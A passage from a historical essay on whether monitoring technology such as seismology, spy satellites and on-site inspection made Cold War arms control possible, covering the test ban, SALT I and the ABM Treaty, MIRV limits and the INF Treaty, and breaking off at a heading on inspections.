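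Verification is a serious issue in only some of these countries, chiefly the United States. Doubts about detecting very small tests still give American opponents a reason to vote no, and the claims about China have strengthened that reason. Senators who want to keep the option of testing would object even without those doubts. If the treaty were in force, it would help with the doubts, because members could request an on-site inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event. But the United States can't get this help until after ratification, as with the calibration data in the 1974 treaty.

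American ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty might persuade China to ratify, and perhaps Russia to ratify again. It would put less pressure on India, which objected in 1996 that the treaty let the established nuclear powers keep their weapons, or on Pakistan, which pays close attention to what India does. North Korea, which has tested more recently than any other country, has not signed the treaty. Better seismometers would not change these three governments' positions.

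## Satellites, SALT I and the ABM Treaty

Spy satellites seem to have done more for arms control than better seismology did. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the superpowers' nuclear missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check it, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit missile launchers and missile defences, and relied mainly on satellites to check compliance. This is probably the strongest evidence for the technology-first position. However, American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union for nearly four years by mid-1964.

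### From Open Skies to Corona

In 1955 Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which each superpower would let the other photograph its territory from aircraft. The Soviet Union rejected it as a cover for spying. The suspicion was reasonable, because the photographs would also have shown where to bomb. In 1963 American officials still thought the Soviet Union's main objection to inspectors was that the inspectors might find targets, according to a secret paper that Coe and Vaynman cite.

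In 1956 the United States began photographing the Soviet Union without its permission, using balloons with cameras and U-2 spy planes. Eisenhower stopped the U-2 flights after one of the planes was lost in May 1960. By then the CIA and the Air Force had been trying for more than a year to get a working camera into orbit, in a programme called Corona. On 18 August 1960 they launched the first satellite to return photographs, and an aircraft caught its film capsule on the way down. That flight covered more ground than all the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union combined, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* (1995).

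Moscow at first opposed spying from orbit. A Soviet writer argued in 1960 that it was illegal, and Soviet diplomats tried to get the United Nations to outlaw it. But *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) notes that in July 1963 Khrushchev suggested using satellites instead of on-site inspection to verify a test ban. The Soviet Union also had its own spy satellites to protect. In *Strategic Arms Limitation and Intelligence*, a talk given during the SALT negotiations, CIA director Richard Helms said the Soviet Union had launched about three times as many as the United States in the previous year.

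In the memorandum *Observation or Espionage* (1974), an official at the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the American reconnaissance satellites, doubted that Moscow had ever really accepted them. He argued that the Soviet government tolerated "observation" from space but still considered espionage illegal. That is a fair reading of Soviet statements, although the satellites had by then operated for about 14 years without interference.

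### What the photographs showed

Corona satellites searched wide areas. Their cameras could at first detect objects 35 to 40 feet (11 to 12 metres) across, and by 1972 objects 6 to 10 feet (2 to 3 metres) across. Gambit, which first flew in 1963, took closer photographs of a small number of places. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* compares Gambit's photographs to those from a U-2 spy plane. Analysts could find a missile base on Corona film and then use Gambit photographs to help work out the range of its missiles. By 1974 American officials believed that their best satellite cameras were better than the best Soviet ones, whose resolution they estimated at three feet (0.9 metres).

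A missile silo is only a few metres wide, but the roads, fences and construction work around it form a recognisable pattern. Submarines and large radars are big enough to recognise directly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Corona satellites eventually revealed every Soviet missile complex and every class of Soviet submarine. But satellite cameras could not show missiles stored in warehouses or how many warheads a missile carried.

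Helms said the CIA could count silos, launch pads and aircraft but could not verify a warhead's yield or accuracy. Mobile intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) were harder to count than silos. The CIA would notice if the Soviet Union deployed them, though perhaps only after a year or so, and would know their number only roughly. Helms still considered a complete ban on them verifiable. His reasoning, which matches the standard of adequate verification, was that the Soviet Union would gain little by hiding a few and the United States would detect a force large enough to matter.

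| Weapon or feature | What American intelligence could monitor | The 1972 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | Their number, with high confidence | No new ones |
| Missile submarines | Boats in service and under construction | Launchers capped |
| Bombers | Their number | No limit |
| Mobile ICBMs | Their existence, after a delay, and their rough number | No limit |
| Missiles in storage | Very little | No limit |
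| Warheads on each missile | Not their number | No limit |
| Missile defence sites | New sites, with high confidence | Two for each side |
| Air-defence missiles adapted for missile defence | Adaptation hard to detect | Testing in that role banned |
| Missile defences using new technology, such as lasers | No assurance | Testing and deployment banned |

### The two agreements and their clauses

Nixon and Brezhnev signed both agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited systems that track incoming missiles by radar and try to shoot them down with interceptors. Each country could defend its capital and one field of ICBM silos, and the two governments later reduced this to one site each. The treaty also capped the number of interceptors and banned basing them in space. The five-year Interim Agreement stopped construction of fixed ICBM launchers and limited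 missile launchers on submarines. It allowed each side to put several warheads on a missile.

Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Instead, both contained the same three clauses:

- Each side would use "national technical means of verification at its disposal", consistently with international law.
- Neither would interfere with the other's national technical means, for example by destroying a satellite.
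- Neither would deliberately conceal its activities in ways that impeded verification, for example by covering new silos.

The clause on concealment exempted existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof, for instance, could keep doing so. Perry reports that Americans later accused the Soviet Union of taking unfair advantage of this exemption.

The phrase "national technical means" originated in the test ban talks, where negotiators in 1961 referred to "existing means of detection". The Soviet side added the word "technical". The phrase's vagueness suited both governments, because American satellites were officially secret and Moscow did not want to agree openly to foreign surveillance of its territory.

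Some American officials wanted to be more explicit. In September 1968 the State Department proposed "maximum, or if necessary, exclusive reliance" on national means, and wanted to tell the Soviet government that these included satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office feared the consequences. A paper that Naka (1969) sent to senior officials in *Background Material for ExCom Meeting of August 7* warned that disclosure might force neutral countries to object to satellites they had quietly tolerated. NASA suggested a separate, openly acknowledged satellite used only to check compliance with the treaty, but the government did not adopt the idea. The euphemism let it use its secret satellites without admitting they existed.

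But the euphemism left it unclear which satellites the treaty protected. The non-interference clause covered only means of verification used in accordance with international law, and Moscow had never accepted that spying from space was lawful. American negotiators planned to state for the record that nobody would have to change current practices. The Soviet delegation agreed to say nothing in reply, but withdrew that promise in February 1972. American agencies then disagreed about whether to press the point, and no treaty text ever defined the difference between permitted observation and espionage.

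### The case for technology first

The 1964 proposal would have frozen both sides' ICBMs, medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. The United States demanded extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union rejected them. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials also worried that inspections would reveal secrets of American warheads and of the devices that helped them get past Soviet defences. The officials concluded that they could not verify a freeze through outside monitoring alone, but that opening missile factories to Soviet inspectors was not in the American interest.

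They argue that satellites ended this deadlock. When American officials came to trust the photographs, they stopped asking for inspectors, which removed a major Soviet objection. Negotiators also changed what they proposed to limit. The freeze was about missiles, but the Interim Agreement was about silos and submarine launchers, which satellites could observe. Launchers were a reasonable substitute, because a spare missile is much less useful in a sudden war without one. It is hard to see any reason for this change except to make the limits easier to monitor. According to a paper released by the National Reconnaissance Office, negotiators are tempted to limit what they can verify, even when other things matter more for stability.

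Helms made the same argument at the time, saying that an agreement as broad as SALT "has had to await the advent" of reliable verification from outside the Soviet Union. The United States would accept only limits it could monitor on its own, and Soviet negotiators did not dispute this. Helms had an interest in crediting satellites because his agency had helped build them, but his account fits what the two governments did.

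The history of Hexagon, a satellite designed to combine Corona's coverage with Gambit's detail, also supports this argument. The Nixon administration cancelled it in the spring of 1969 to save money, but Nixon reversed the decision after a CIA official pointed out that the American proposals for SALT depended on its photographs. Hexagon first flew in June 1971, less than a year before the agreements. The prospect of an agreement thus helped to produce the satellite, although the satellite also helped to produce the agreements and its timing fits the technology-first position well.

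### Eight years, not fifteen

In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman date SALT I to 1979, the year of SALT II. They therefore count fifteen years between the freeze proposal and SALT I, and identify the launch of American spy satellites as the change in between. The gap was actually eight years, and the satellites were in use before it began. Corona returned its first film almost four years before senior American officials approved a paper, dated 6 June 1964, on how to verify the freeze. Gambit had been flying since 1963. According to the State Department's *Summary of Actions*, the officials asked for a secret annex on how intelligence would help to verify the freeze and how a treaty might endanger intelligence sources.

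Improvements in the satellites might explain why the freeze failed and SALT I succeeded, although their launch can't. Corona's cameras became several times sharper, and its film load grew from 10 pounds to 80, so a later mission could photograph 8.4 million square nautical miles, compared with 1.65 million on the first successful flight. By 1968 American analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. This claim is much harder to support than a claim to have found a new base, because the analysts had to be confident that they had looked everywhere a base might be. Governments have to make this kind of claim when they verify a limit.

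Even the best version of the technology-first argument, which dates the breakthrough to when officials trusted their satellites, places it well before 1972. Perry reports that by 1965 some American arms control officials thought they could verify limits on launchers without inspectors. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, publicly suggested that the United States rely on its own means of verification. After July 1968 the government was privately prepared to do so, although it officially kept asking for inspections until 1970.

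Nobody can say whether the satellites of 1964 could have verified a freeze on launchers, because the United States proposed to limit missiles instead. If it had been willing to accept limits on only silos and submarines, less capable instruments might have been enough.

Coe and Vaynman say that SALT I differed from the freeze only in its method of verification and its focus on launchers, but by their own description the freeze would also have covered bombers and medium-range missiles, which SALT I did not limit. Bombers were among the easiest weapons to count, so a lack of monitoring does not explain why SALT I left them out.

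### What else changed after 1964

A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind. Coe and Vaynman mention this in a footnote, but it was probably reason enough for Moscow to refuse, however the Americans proposed to check compliance. In October 1968 American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet policy aimed to narrow and eventually overcome the American lead in long-range weapons, according to the State Department's *Soviet Strategic Attack Forces* (1968). Better American cameras would not have changed that aim.

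By October 1972 the Soviet Union had largely caught up. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* counted 1,527 Soviet ICBM launchers, compared with 1,054 American ones, and 516 Soviet missile launchers on submarines. The agency judged that large-scale deployment of Soviet ICBMs had ended. A limit on new launchers now required Moscow to give up much less, and it also protected the position the Soviet Union had reached.

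Missile defence gave both governments another reason to negotiate. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) explains that President Johnson was paying for the Vietnam War and an ambitious social programme, and wanted to avoid an expensive race to build defences. He also feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back while Moscow did not, so he wanted a treaty that bound both sides. His officials doubted that defences would make the country safer, since each side could respond by building more missiles. In the State Department's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1968), American analysts expected competition for resources in Moscow to increase, both between civilian and military programmes and within the armed forces.

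The Soviet government at first rebuffed Johnson's proposal. According to a document at the National Security Archive, the delay was partly due to opposition in Moscow, apparently centred on the military, and the first public sign of a change came in a Soviet speech at the United Nations in April 1968. On 1 July the two governments announced that they would hold talks. American intelligence agencies did not complete a formal estimate of their ability to monitor limits on Soviet strategic weapons until 18 July. They had presumably discussed the question before, but the United States announced the talks without waiting for their final answer.

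The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August stopped Johnson from opening negotiations before he left office. Nixon delayed them until November 1969 while his administration reviewed its position. Part of this second delay concerned verification. The State Department's *Preface* to its SALT documents says that a Verification Panel, created in July 1969 to judge whether the United States could monitor an agreement, met nearly fifty times during the talks. Helms admitted that earlier preparations had been inadequate. The same preface notes that Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, saw SALT as a tool of détente that would give them leverage over Moscow on other matters.

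Congress changed the American position on missile defence. Nixon planned a system called Safeguard, with a dozen sites. In August 1969 the vice-president had to break a 50–50 tie in the Senate over funding the first phase. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, had championed Safeguard but came to doubt that Congress would pay for all of it. They began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to whatever Congress would let the United States build. In April 1970 the American negotiators proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviet side immediately accepted low limits in principle.

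The two governments then argued over whether the United States could have more sites than the Soviet Union, a dispute that better satellites could not have settled. When the Senate seemed willing to fund more sites, the Defense Department demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators later reduced this to two for one, while the Soviet side insisted on equality. The dispute lasted most of a year before Nixon and Kissinger decided that only equality was negotiable.

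### Did officials think they could monitor an agreement?

Declassified documents suggest that American policymakers had confidence in satellite monitoring, and that some were more confident in it than the people who ran the satellites. According to Perry, the American position assumed that US monitoring could provide conclusive evidence of a violation, and that Moscow could not hide a build-up long enough, or well enough, to threaten the strategic balance. The reasoning was that Soviet leaders would make no serious attempt to cheat as long as they believed both.

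The Americans knew a great deal about the main Soviet forces. When the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, described some Soviet ICBMs to the Soviet delegation, its members raised their eyebrows and took notes. Helms explained that the whole American delegation knew facts about Soviet weapons that few of the Soviet delegates had access to.

Yet officers at the National Reconnaissance Office thought the negotiators expected too much of its satellites. One wrote that the office's representative needed to "temper the optimism" about them, and another complained that other agencies were speaking for the office. The Space Review found little early scepticism among officials outside the office. People who wanted a treaty may have been too ready to believe they could verify it. But the officers' worries are compatible with Helms's confidence about silos, because some of the proposed limits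 were much harder to monitor than silos.

Searching for mobile missile defences was one of the harder tasks. In the most demanding case, the office expected to photograph built-up areas twice every six months to look for them, and to photograph naval targets every two months. It would then need six Hexagon and six Gambit missions a year instead of four of each, at an extra cost of $96 million for Hexagon and $48 million for Gambit.

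Another worry was the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. Some American military officials feared that the Soviet Union could upgrade it to intercept ballistic missiles, which would let Moscow build a national missile defence disguised as air defence. CIA analysts thought this unlikely. In June 1970 a Soviet official told the Americans that an upgrade would mean replacing almost every component. This reassured the Americans, although it came from a conversation rather than from satellite photographs. After the treaty was signed, General Lew Allen, who oversaw several American satellite programmes, still wrote that a missile defence masquerading as air defence "poses difficult problems".

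### Which terms needed satellites

Satellites can fairly be called a precondition for limits on silos, submarines and missile defence sites. The United States insisted on monitoring such limits, and in 1970 the Soviet Union ruled out all on-site inspection. Without satellites, one of the two governments would have had to accept something it had refused for more than twenty years. The United States could tolerate some error in satellite monitoring, because fifty hidden silos would have added only about 3 per cent to the Soviet ICBM launchers that the CIA counted in 1972. A third missile defence site would have been a proportionally much larger breach, but its construction and large radars would have been hard to conceal.

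The limits of satellite monitoring only partly explain the delay in reaching an agreement, however. In 1964 the United States wanted a freeze but lacked monitoring that it trusted to verify one. The Soviet Union had no reason to accept a freeze that would lock in its numerical inferiority, so better cameras alone would probably have changed nothing. By 1968 the American government was privately ready to rely on satellites to check launchers. The remaining delays came mostly from the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the change of president and bargaining over the terms.

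Other parts of the agreements did not depend on reliable monitoring. Helms said he could not promise to monitor a ban on laser defences until somebody told him what such a defence would look like. The ABM Treaty nevertheless banned testing and deploying defences based on such new technologies. The two governments also restricted testing of air-defence missiles, although Allen doubted the United States could easily detect a disguised system.

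The governments did not adopt a version of the ABM Treaty that would have been easier to verify. Some American officials favoured a complete ban on missile defences, under which any test of a component would have been a violation. Maurer finds that Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating in order to keep a site and the right to test.

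## Why SALT I did not ban multiple warheads

The 1972 agreements limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun to deploy multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) in mid-1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974. Without inspectors, nobody could count the warheads on missiles already in their silos, and the Heritage Foundation gives this as the reason SALT I did not ban MIRVs. But the United States could probably have monitored a ban on testing MIRVs from outside the Soviet Union throughout the SALT I talks.

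### How a MIRVed missile works

A ballistic missile's main engines burn for only the first few minutes of flight. The warhead then coasts through space and falls, and where it lands depends on its speed and direction when it starts to coast. A MIRVed missile carries its warheads on a "bus", a small vehicle with its own engine and guidance. The bus puts itself on course for the first target and releases a warhead, then changes its speed or direction slightly and releases the next. Small changes are enough because two warheads that drift apart at 50 metres per second for 20 minutes land roughly 60 km apart.

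Some older missiles carried several warheads but could not aim them separately. These multiple reentry vehicles, or MRVs, all fell around one target. The Soviet Union had tested a set of three on its largest ICBM, the SS-9.

MIRVs could overwhelm missile defences, which was one of the main American reasons for building them. They also made it more tempting to strike first, because one missile with several accurate warheads could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos. In 1969 ACDA predicted that 400 Soviet SS-9s could carry 3,200 warheads by 1978, about three for every American ICBM. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, thought such fears were exaggerated because missile submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate.

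### What could be seen from outside

Satellites cannot see the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, told the Senate in 1970 that a country could replace one large warhead with several small ones without changing the outside of the missile. Inspectors would have to look inside the nose cone or X-ray it at close range, and arrive with too little notice for the country to swap the warheads first.

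Flight tests are much easier to monitor. A long-range missile travels thousands of kilometres, so radars can follow it, and ships and aircraft near the impact area can watch the warheads come down. Potter cites the arms control researcher Ted Greenwood, who judged that the United States could detect every long-range missile fired from Soviet test sites and could easily recognise a test with multiple warheads.

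The missile also transmits telemetry, the data that engineers need to learn how it performed, such as its acceleration and the pressure in its engines. A foreign listening station can record these signals. The bus gets lighter and its motion changes each time it releases a warhead, so the data can help show how many it released. However, a country can encrypt its telemetry.

Telling MIRVs from MRVs was harder. Greenwood warned that engineers could program a bus to release its warheads close together, making a MIRV test look like an MRV test. A ban on testing any missile with more than one warhead would solve this problem. A country might also try to cheat by testing the bus with a single warhead, but Potter thought other countries would probably detect the release. A test without the bus would not show that the whole system worked.

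A country cheating on a ban on MIRV tests would have had to hide many of them. The United States had carried out seven MIRV tests on its Minuteman ICBM by June 1969 and planned 21 more in the following year. If the other side had only an even chance of recognising each test, independent of the others, a country would have about one chance in a thousand of hiding ten. But once it had finished testing, it could install MIRVs without foreign sensors being able to detect it. A ban could therefore be monitored from outside only if it stopped testing before MIRVs were ready to install.

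### The MIRV Panel

In June 1969 Kissinger set up a MIRV Panel of officials from the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, ACDA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It reported to him on 23 July. Perez, in *The Technological Consequences of a MIRV Flight Ban*, a covering memorandum for the report, told Kissinger that an agreement would have to ban tests of:

- All multiple reentry vehicles, including MRVs.
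- Manoeuvring reentry vehicles and manoeuvring buses.
- Mechanisms for dispensing several warheads.
- Devices that help warheads penetrate defences inside the atmosphere, such as decoys.

Other restrictions would help but were not essential. The two sides could confine missile tests to agreed ranges, announce them in advance and promise to keep transmitting telemetry. They could also stop launching several satellites on one rocket, because a country might use such launches to develop a dispenser for warheads.

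Perez, a State Department intelligence official, saw "little prospect" of finding out how many Soviet missiles carried multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) if the Soviet Union developed them before a ban. Perez thought only "highly intrusive on-site inspections" could reveal the number. The panel's members disagreed about whether a ban would work. Since 1967, the Joint Chiefs had demanded inspectors even for a test ban.

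Perez thought the United States would find it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to deploy MIRVs secretly, and that Moscow would know this. Presumably this was because Congress and the press followed American weapons programmes closely. Both sides might have been able to verify a ban on testing and deployment, with the United States using sensors to detect Soviet tests and Soviet officials tracking American deployments through public information. However, the United States could still prepare for the ban to end, for example by converting submarines to carry the new Poseidon missile. Moscow might also suspect that American MIRVs were already accurate enough to destroy silos, although American officials doubted it.

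### The proposals of 1970

In 1969 Gerard Smith, who headed ACDA and the US SALT delegation, proposed "Stop Where We Are", a freeze that would ban both MIRVs and missile defences. Nixon forbade him to put it to the Soviet delegation, according to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016). Neither side raised MIRVs at the first SALT meetings that winter.

In March 1970 Nixon asked for four possible negotiating positions. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* (1970) lists them, and only one included a ban on MIRVs. Kieninger writes that Kissinger chose option B, which permitted MIRVs according to Kieninger's own list. This is probably a slip, because Kieninger then describes an American proposal to ban them. The Soviet Union responded in April by proposing a different ban.

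| | American proposal | Soviet proposal | Could the United States check Soviet compliance from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flight tests** | Banned | Allowed | Yes |
| **Production** | Allowed | Banned | No |
| **Deployment** | Banned | Banned | Not once testing was complete |
| **On-site inspection** | Required | None | |

Each proposal favoured the side that made it. The United States would finish testing its MIRVs that summer, so under its own proposal it could have built up a stock of them while the Soviet Union could not have begun testing. Moscow would also have had to let inspectors examine its missiles. The Soviet proposal would have stopped American deployment and left Soviet engineers free to catch up. The United States would have had no way to check that Soviet factories were not making MIRVs or that silos did not contain them.

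*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which appear to be official American briefing notes, blame Moscow for the failure to ban multiple warheads. They describe testing and deployment as the most verifiable activities, but also describe production and deployment as essentially unverifiable, so they contradict themselves on deployment. The real technical difference between the American and Soviet proposals was that only the American one banned tests.

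### Did Washington expect a refusal?

Some American officials expected Moscow to refuse the inspections. A month before the proposal, the State Department memorandum *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970) predicted that inspection of warheads on deployed missiles "would almost certainly not be negotiable". Scoville told the Senate the same thing, and doubted that the United States would accept such inspections either.

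Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger demanded inspections so that Moscow would refuse. Congress and the public wanted a ban on multiple warheads (MIRVs), and a failed proposal might satisfy them. On this view, the two men wanted to keep the American lead in warheads to offset the growing number of Soviet missiles. In October 1969, Nixon had privately described MIRVs as the issue "we really want to hold the line on". Kissinger had also advised him against a moratorium on testing them. *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) reports that both men had rejected a complete ban on testing and deployment.

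This is good evidence that Nixon did not want a ban, but it doesn't show why the proposal included inspections. The Joint Chiefs had asked for inspections long before Nixon took office, and he may have needed their support to get any treaty through the Senate. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, also had doubts about verification that may have been sincere. In June 1969 he thought a MIRV ban was in the American interest, but by September he opposed it because he believed the United States could not monitor Soviet missile defences. If Moscow secretly built more defences, the United States might need MIRVs to get through them.

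The American government never offered a test ban without inspectors, which is a clearer sign of its priorities. In June 1970 the president's outside advisers on arms control told him that on-site inspection would add very little confidence. The group, chaired by John McCloy, included the former secretary of state Dean Rusk and Harold Brown, a member of the SALT delegation. The advisers wrote again in December, in a letter that the National Security Archive has published, after the Soviet Union repeated its proposal to ban production and deployment and began SS-9 tests that might be the start of a MIRV programme. They recommended adding a flight-test ban to the Soviet proposal. While the two sides negotiated, the Soviet Union would stop testing and the United States would restrain its own deployment. The advisers believed that American monitoring was still good enough, provided the Soviet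 Union stopped testing before it made its new warheads more accurate.

Kissinger replied that the Soviet delegation had been "extremely coy" about its proposal and did not seem serious about it. He promised to study the idea, but the United States did not propose it.

### Would Moscow have agreed?

Kissinger may have been right about the Soviet Union. Spiers warned in March 1970 that Moscow might reject a test ban because the United States had tested enough to deploy MIRVs with confidence and the Soviet Union had not. He called this "a negotiability problem rather than a verification problem". Even a ban on production and deployment would have left the United States with an advantage, because it would have kept a tested design that it could build if the treaty collapsed. The American ability to resume quickly, which McCloy's committee mentioned as a reason to accept a standstill, would have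 given Moscow a reason to refuse one.

Nobody had offered the Soviet Union a test ban that came with a production ban and without inspectors, so, as the advisers pointed out, it had never refused one. American records can't show whether the Soviet leaders would have accepted, and Brezhnev's later refusal is weak evidence because the offer he refused was one-sided. In May 1973 Kissinger proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept those it had. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

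American unwillingness to accept a ban is the best-documented obstacle in 1969 and 1970, and Soviet unwillingness probably became another as the United States neared the end of its testing. Verification was a more serious obstacle to a deployment ban than to a test ban. Some Defense Department officials thought Soviet tests of multiple warheads had already gone too far for a test ban to work, although Spiers disagreed. The Soviet Union did not start its main series of MIRV tests until the summer of 1973, more than three years later.

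### The growth in warheads

Both sides soon had many more warheads, as officials had predicted. The first row of the table counts missiles, each of which could attack only one target. The other rows count warheads.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in mid-1969 | 1,710 | 1,224 |
| Spiers's 1970 projection for the mid-1970s, without limits | Over 7,000 | Up to 3,600 |
| White House figures for missile forces under SALT I, June 1972 | About 5,900 | About 3,700 |
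| Spiers's 1970 projection for 1980, without limits | No figure | Up to 4,600 |

According to Kieninger, the Soviet Union added about 500 warheads a year to its ICBMs starting in 1974. Some American intelligence projections reached 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, although at 500 a year the Soviet Union would have added only about 5,500 by 1985.

Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could eventually carry more warheads. Spiers estimated that an SS-9 could lift seven times as much as a Minuteman. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". By March 1973 Kissinger worried that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would create an "unbelievable strategic problem". In 1974 he said publicly that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs.

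### Later ways to count warheads

Negotiators eventually found a way to limit deployed MIRVs without looking inside the missiles. *SALT Verification Panel Meeting* (Weiss, 1973) records a discussion that September in which Kissinger argued that any new Soviet missile of a type built for MIRVs should count towards a MIRV limit, even if it carried only one warhead. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would have to modify its silos for these missiles, which would help satellites identify them. The Defense Intelligence Agency was less sure, and Admiral Zumwalt, representing the Joint Chiefs, said that none of the partial limits under discussion was adequately verifiable.

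SALT II adopted a version of this rule in 1979. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. The other side could use sensors to establish what the type had carried in tests, and satellites to count its launchers. If a country had 300 missiles of such a type and put MIRVs on only 200, all 300 still counted. The other 100 used up part of the country's allowance for MIRVed missiles, but the other side did not need to know which missiles had one warhead.

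The arms control expert Jan Lodal pointed out a weakness in the rule. Two different missiles might fit the same launcher, as the American Minuteman II and the MIRVed Minuteman III nearly did. Counting every launcher that could hold a MIRVed missile would then include many that held other missiles. SALT II also counted launchers of types developed and tested for MIRVed missiles, but no rule based on launchers could reveal whether a country had moved or added a single warhead. High limits made this less serious. At Vladivostok in 1974, Brezhnev and President Ford had agreed to allow each side 1,320 MIRVed missiles, and Lodal calculated that the Soviet Union could not reach that number before about 1981, even with a crash programme.

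Potter called it a "myth" that the chance to get rid of already deployed MIRVs had passed. He proposed banning further flight tests of MIRVed land-based missiles. The United States was testing about seven Minuteman IIIs a year to check that they still worked as they aged. Without such tests, commanders would gradually lose confidence in the missiles and might replace them with single-warhead ones. The Air Force had told Congress that cutting its tests of all ICBMs from an average of 43 a year to between five and ten would seriously reduce its confidence in them.

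A ban on testing MIRVs would have been easy to monitor, because sensors only had to detect the tests. But it would not have guaranteed that anyone removed a warhead, and a government might have kept unreliable MIRVs for attacking cities, which requires less accuracy. Potter thought that opposition from the armed services was a bigger obstacle than verification. He also noted that by 1974 Kissinger seemed to think the verification problem could be solved but expected others in the administration to use it to block SALT II.

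The START I treaty of 1991 let inspectors count the warheads directly. Each side could conduct up to ten of these inspections a year. The inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the host opened its nose section so they could check that it carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to that type. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design. START I also required both sides to exchange telemetry from their flight tests and, with few exceptions, banned encrypting it.

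In 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but allowed them on submarines. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1996. The Russian parliament did not approve it until 2000, and said it could take effect only if the United States approved agreements connected with the ABM Treaty. The Senate never approved them. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. American and Russian inspectors had by then been counting each other's warheads for about seven years.

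## The INF Treaty and on-site inspection

On 8 December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The treaty let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases and stationed others at the gates of a Soviet missile factory, several years before START I let them count warheads. Soviet leaders had refused inspections like these for decades. The treaty is good evidence for the technology-first position if a new method of inspection overcame their objections, but most of the methods were simple, and by 1987 the Soviet Union had new leaders.

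### Why satellites were not enough

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 missile in 1977. Each one could carry three separately aimed warheads up to 5,000 km and launch from the large truck that carried it. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy 108 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe, and to offer Moscow negotiations at the same time. The NATO missiles were also mobile, and the Pershing II could reach Soviet targets within minutes.

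Satellites counted silos for SALT, but a launcher on a truck can leave its base at night. Coe and Vaynman quote Kenneth Adelman, the head of ACDA, who warned in 1987 that mobile launchers were far easier to conceal than silos.

Satellites could find the bases where Soviet forces normally kept the SS-20. By January 1985 the United States had counted at least 396 launchers at these bases, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988). But the United States could not be sure how many launchers were elsewhere or how many spare missiles were in storage. The SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted, also travelled on a truck and looked much like the SS-20, so an analyst might not be able to tell which of the two a good photograph showed.

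### Two rounds of talks

In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which both sides would give up their intermediate-range missiles. Soviet negotiators proposed a limit of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side, with British and French forces counted in NATO's total. That would have left no room for the new American missiles. In 1983 the United States offered any equal ceiling up to 572 warheads, and in November it suggested 420. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had just offered to keep about 420 SS-20 warheads in Europe, but his terms allowed the United States none. On 23 November, as the first American missiles arrived in Europe, the Soviet delegation walked out.

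Coe and Vaynman argue that this round failed because both governments thought inspections would endanger their secrets, and they date the American proposal for "anytime, anywhere" inspections to these years. According to ACDA's history, however, the Americans insisted from the start that any limit be verifiable, and the two sides argued about who could have missiles. ACDA dates the detailed American inspection plan to 12 March 1987, the same month that the newspaper article Coe and Vaynman cite for the earlier date appeared. ACDA wrote its history for the Senate and had reason to emphasise Soviet stubbornness, but the two sides' offers support its account. One government wanted equal ceilings and the other wanted the American ceiling to be zero, and better verification could not have reconciled those positions.

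The talks resumed in March 1985, just after Gorbachev came to power, and the United States kept deploying missiles during them. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in principle on a limit of 100 warheads each, with none in Europe. They also agreed to exchange data, watch each other destroy missiles and inspect those that remained. But Gorbachev would not sign an INF agreement unless Reagan accepted restrictions on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his programme to develop missile defences.

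The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, dropped that condition on 26 February 1987. The National Security Archive (2019) published summaries of the session and of a memorandum that Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote the day before. Yakovlev argued that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and that only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before he left office. He also argued that the initiative would limit the damage to Moscow's image in Europe when Soviet nuclear testing resumed. Neither argument concerned inspection. In July Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all the missiles, including those in Asia and those with ranges of only 500 to 1,000 km.

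### The retreat from "anytime, anywhere"

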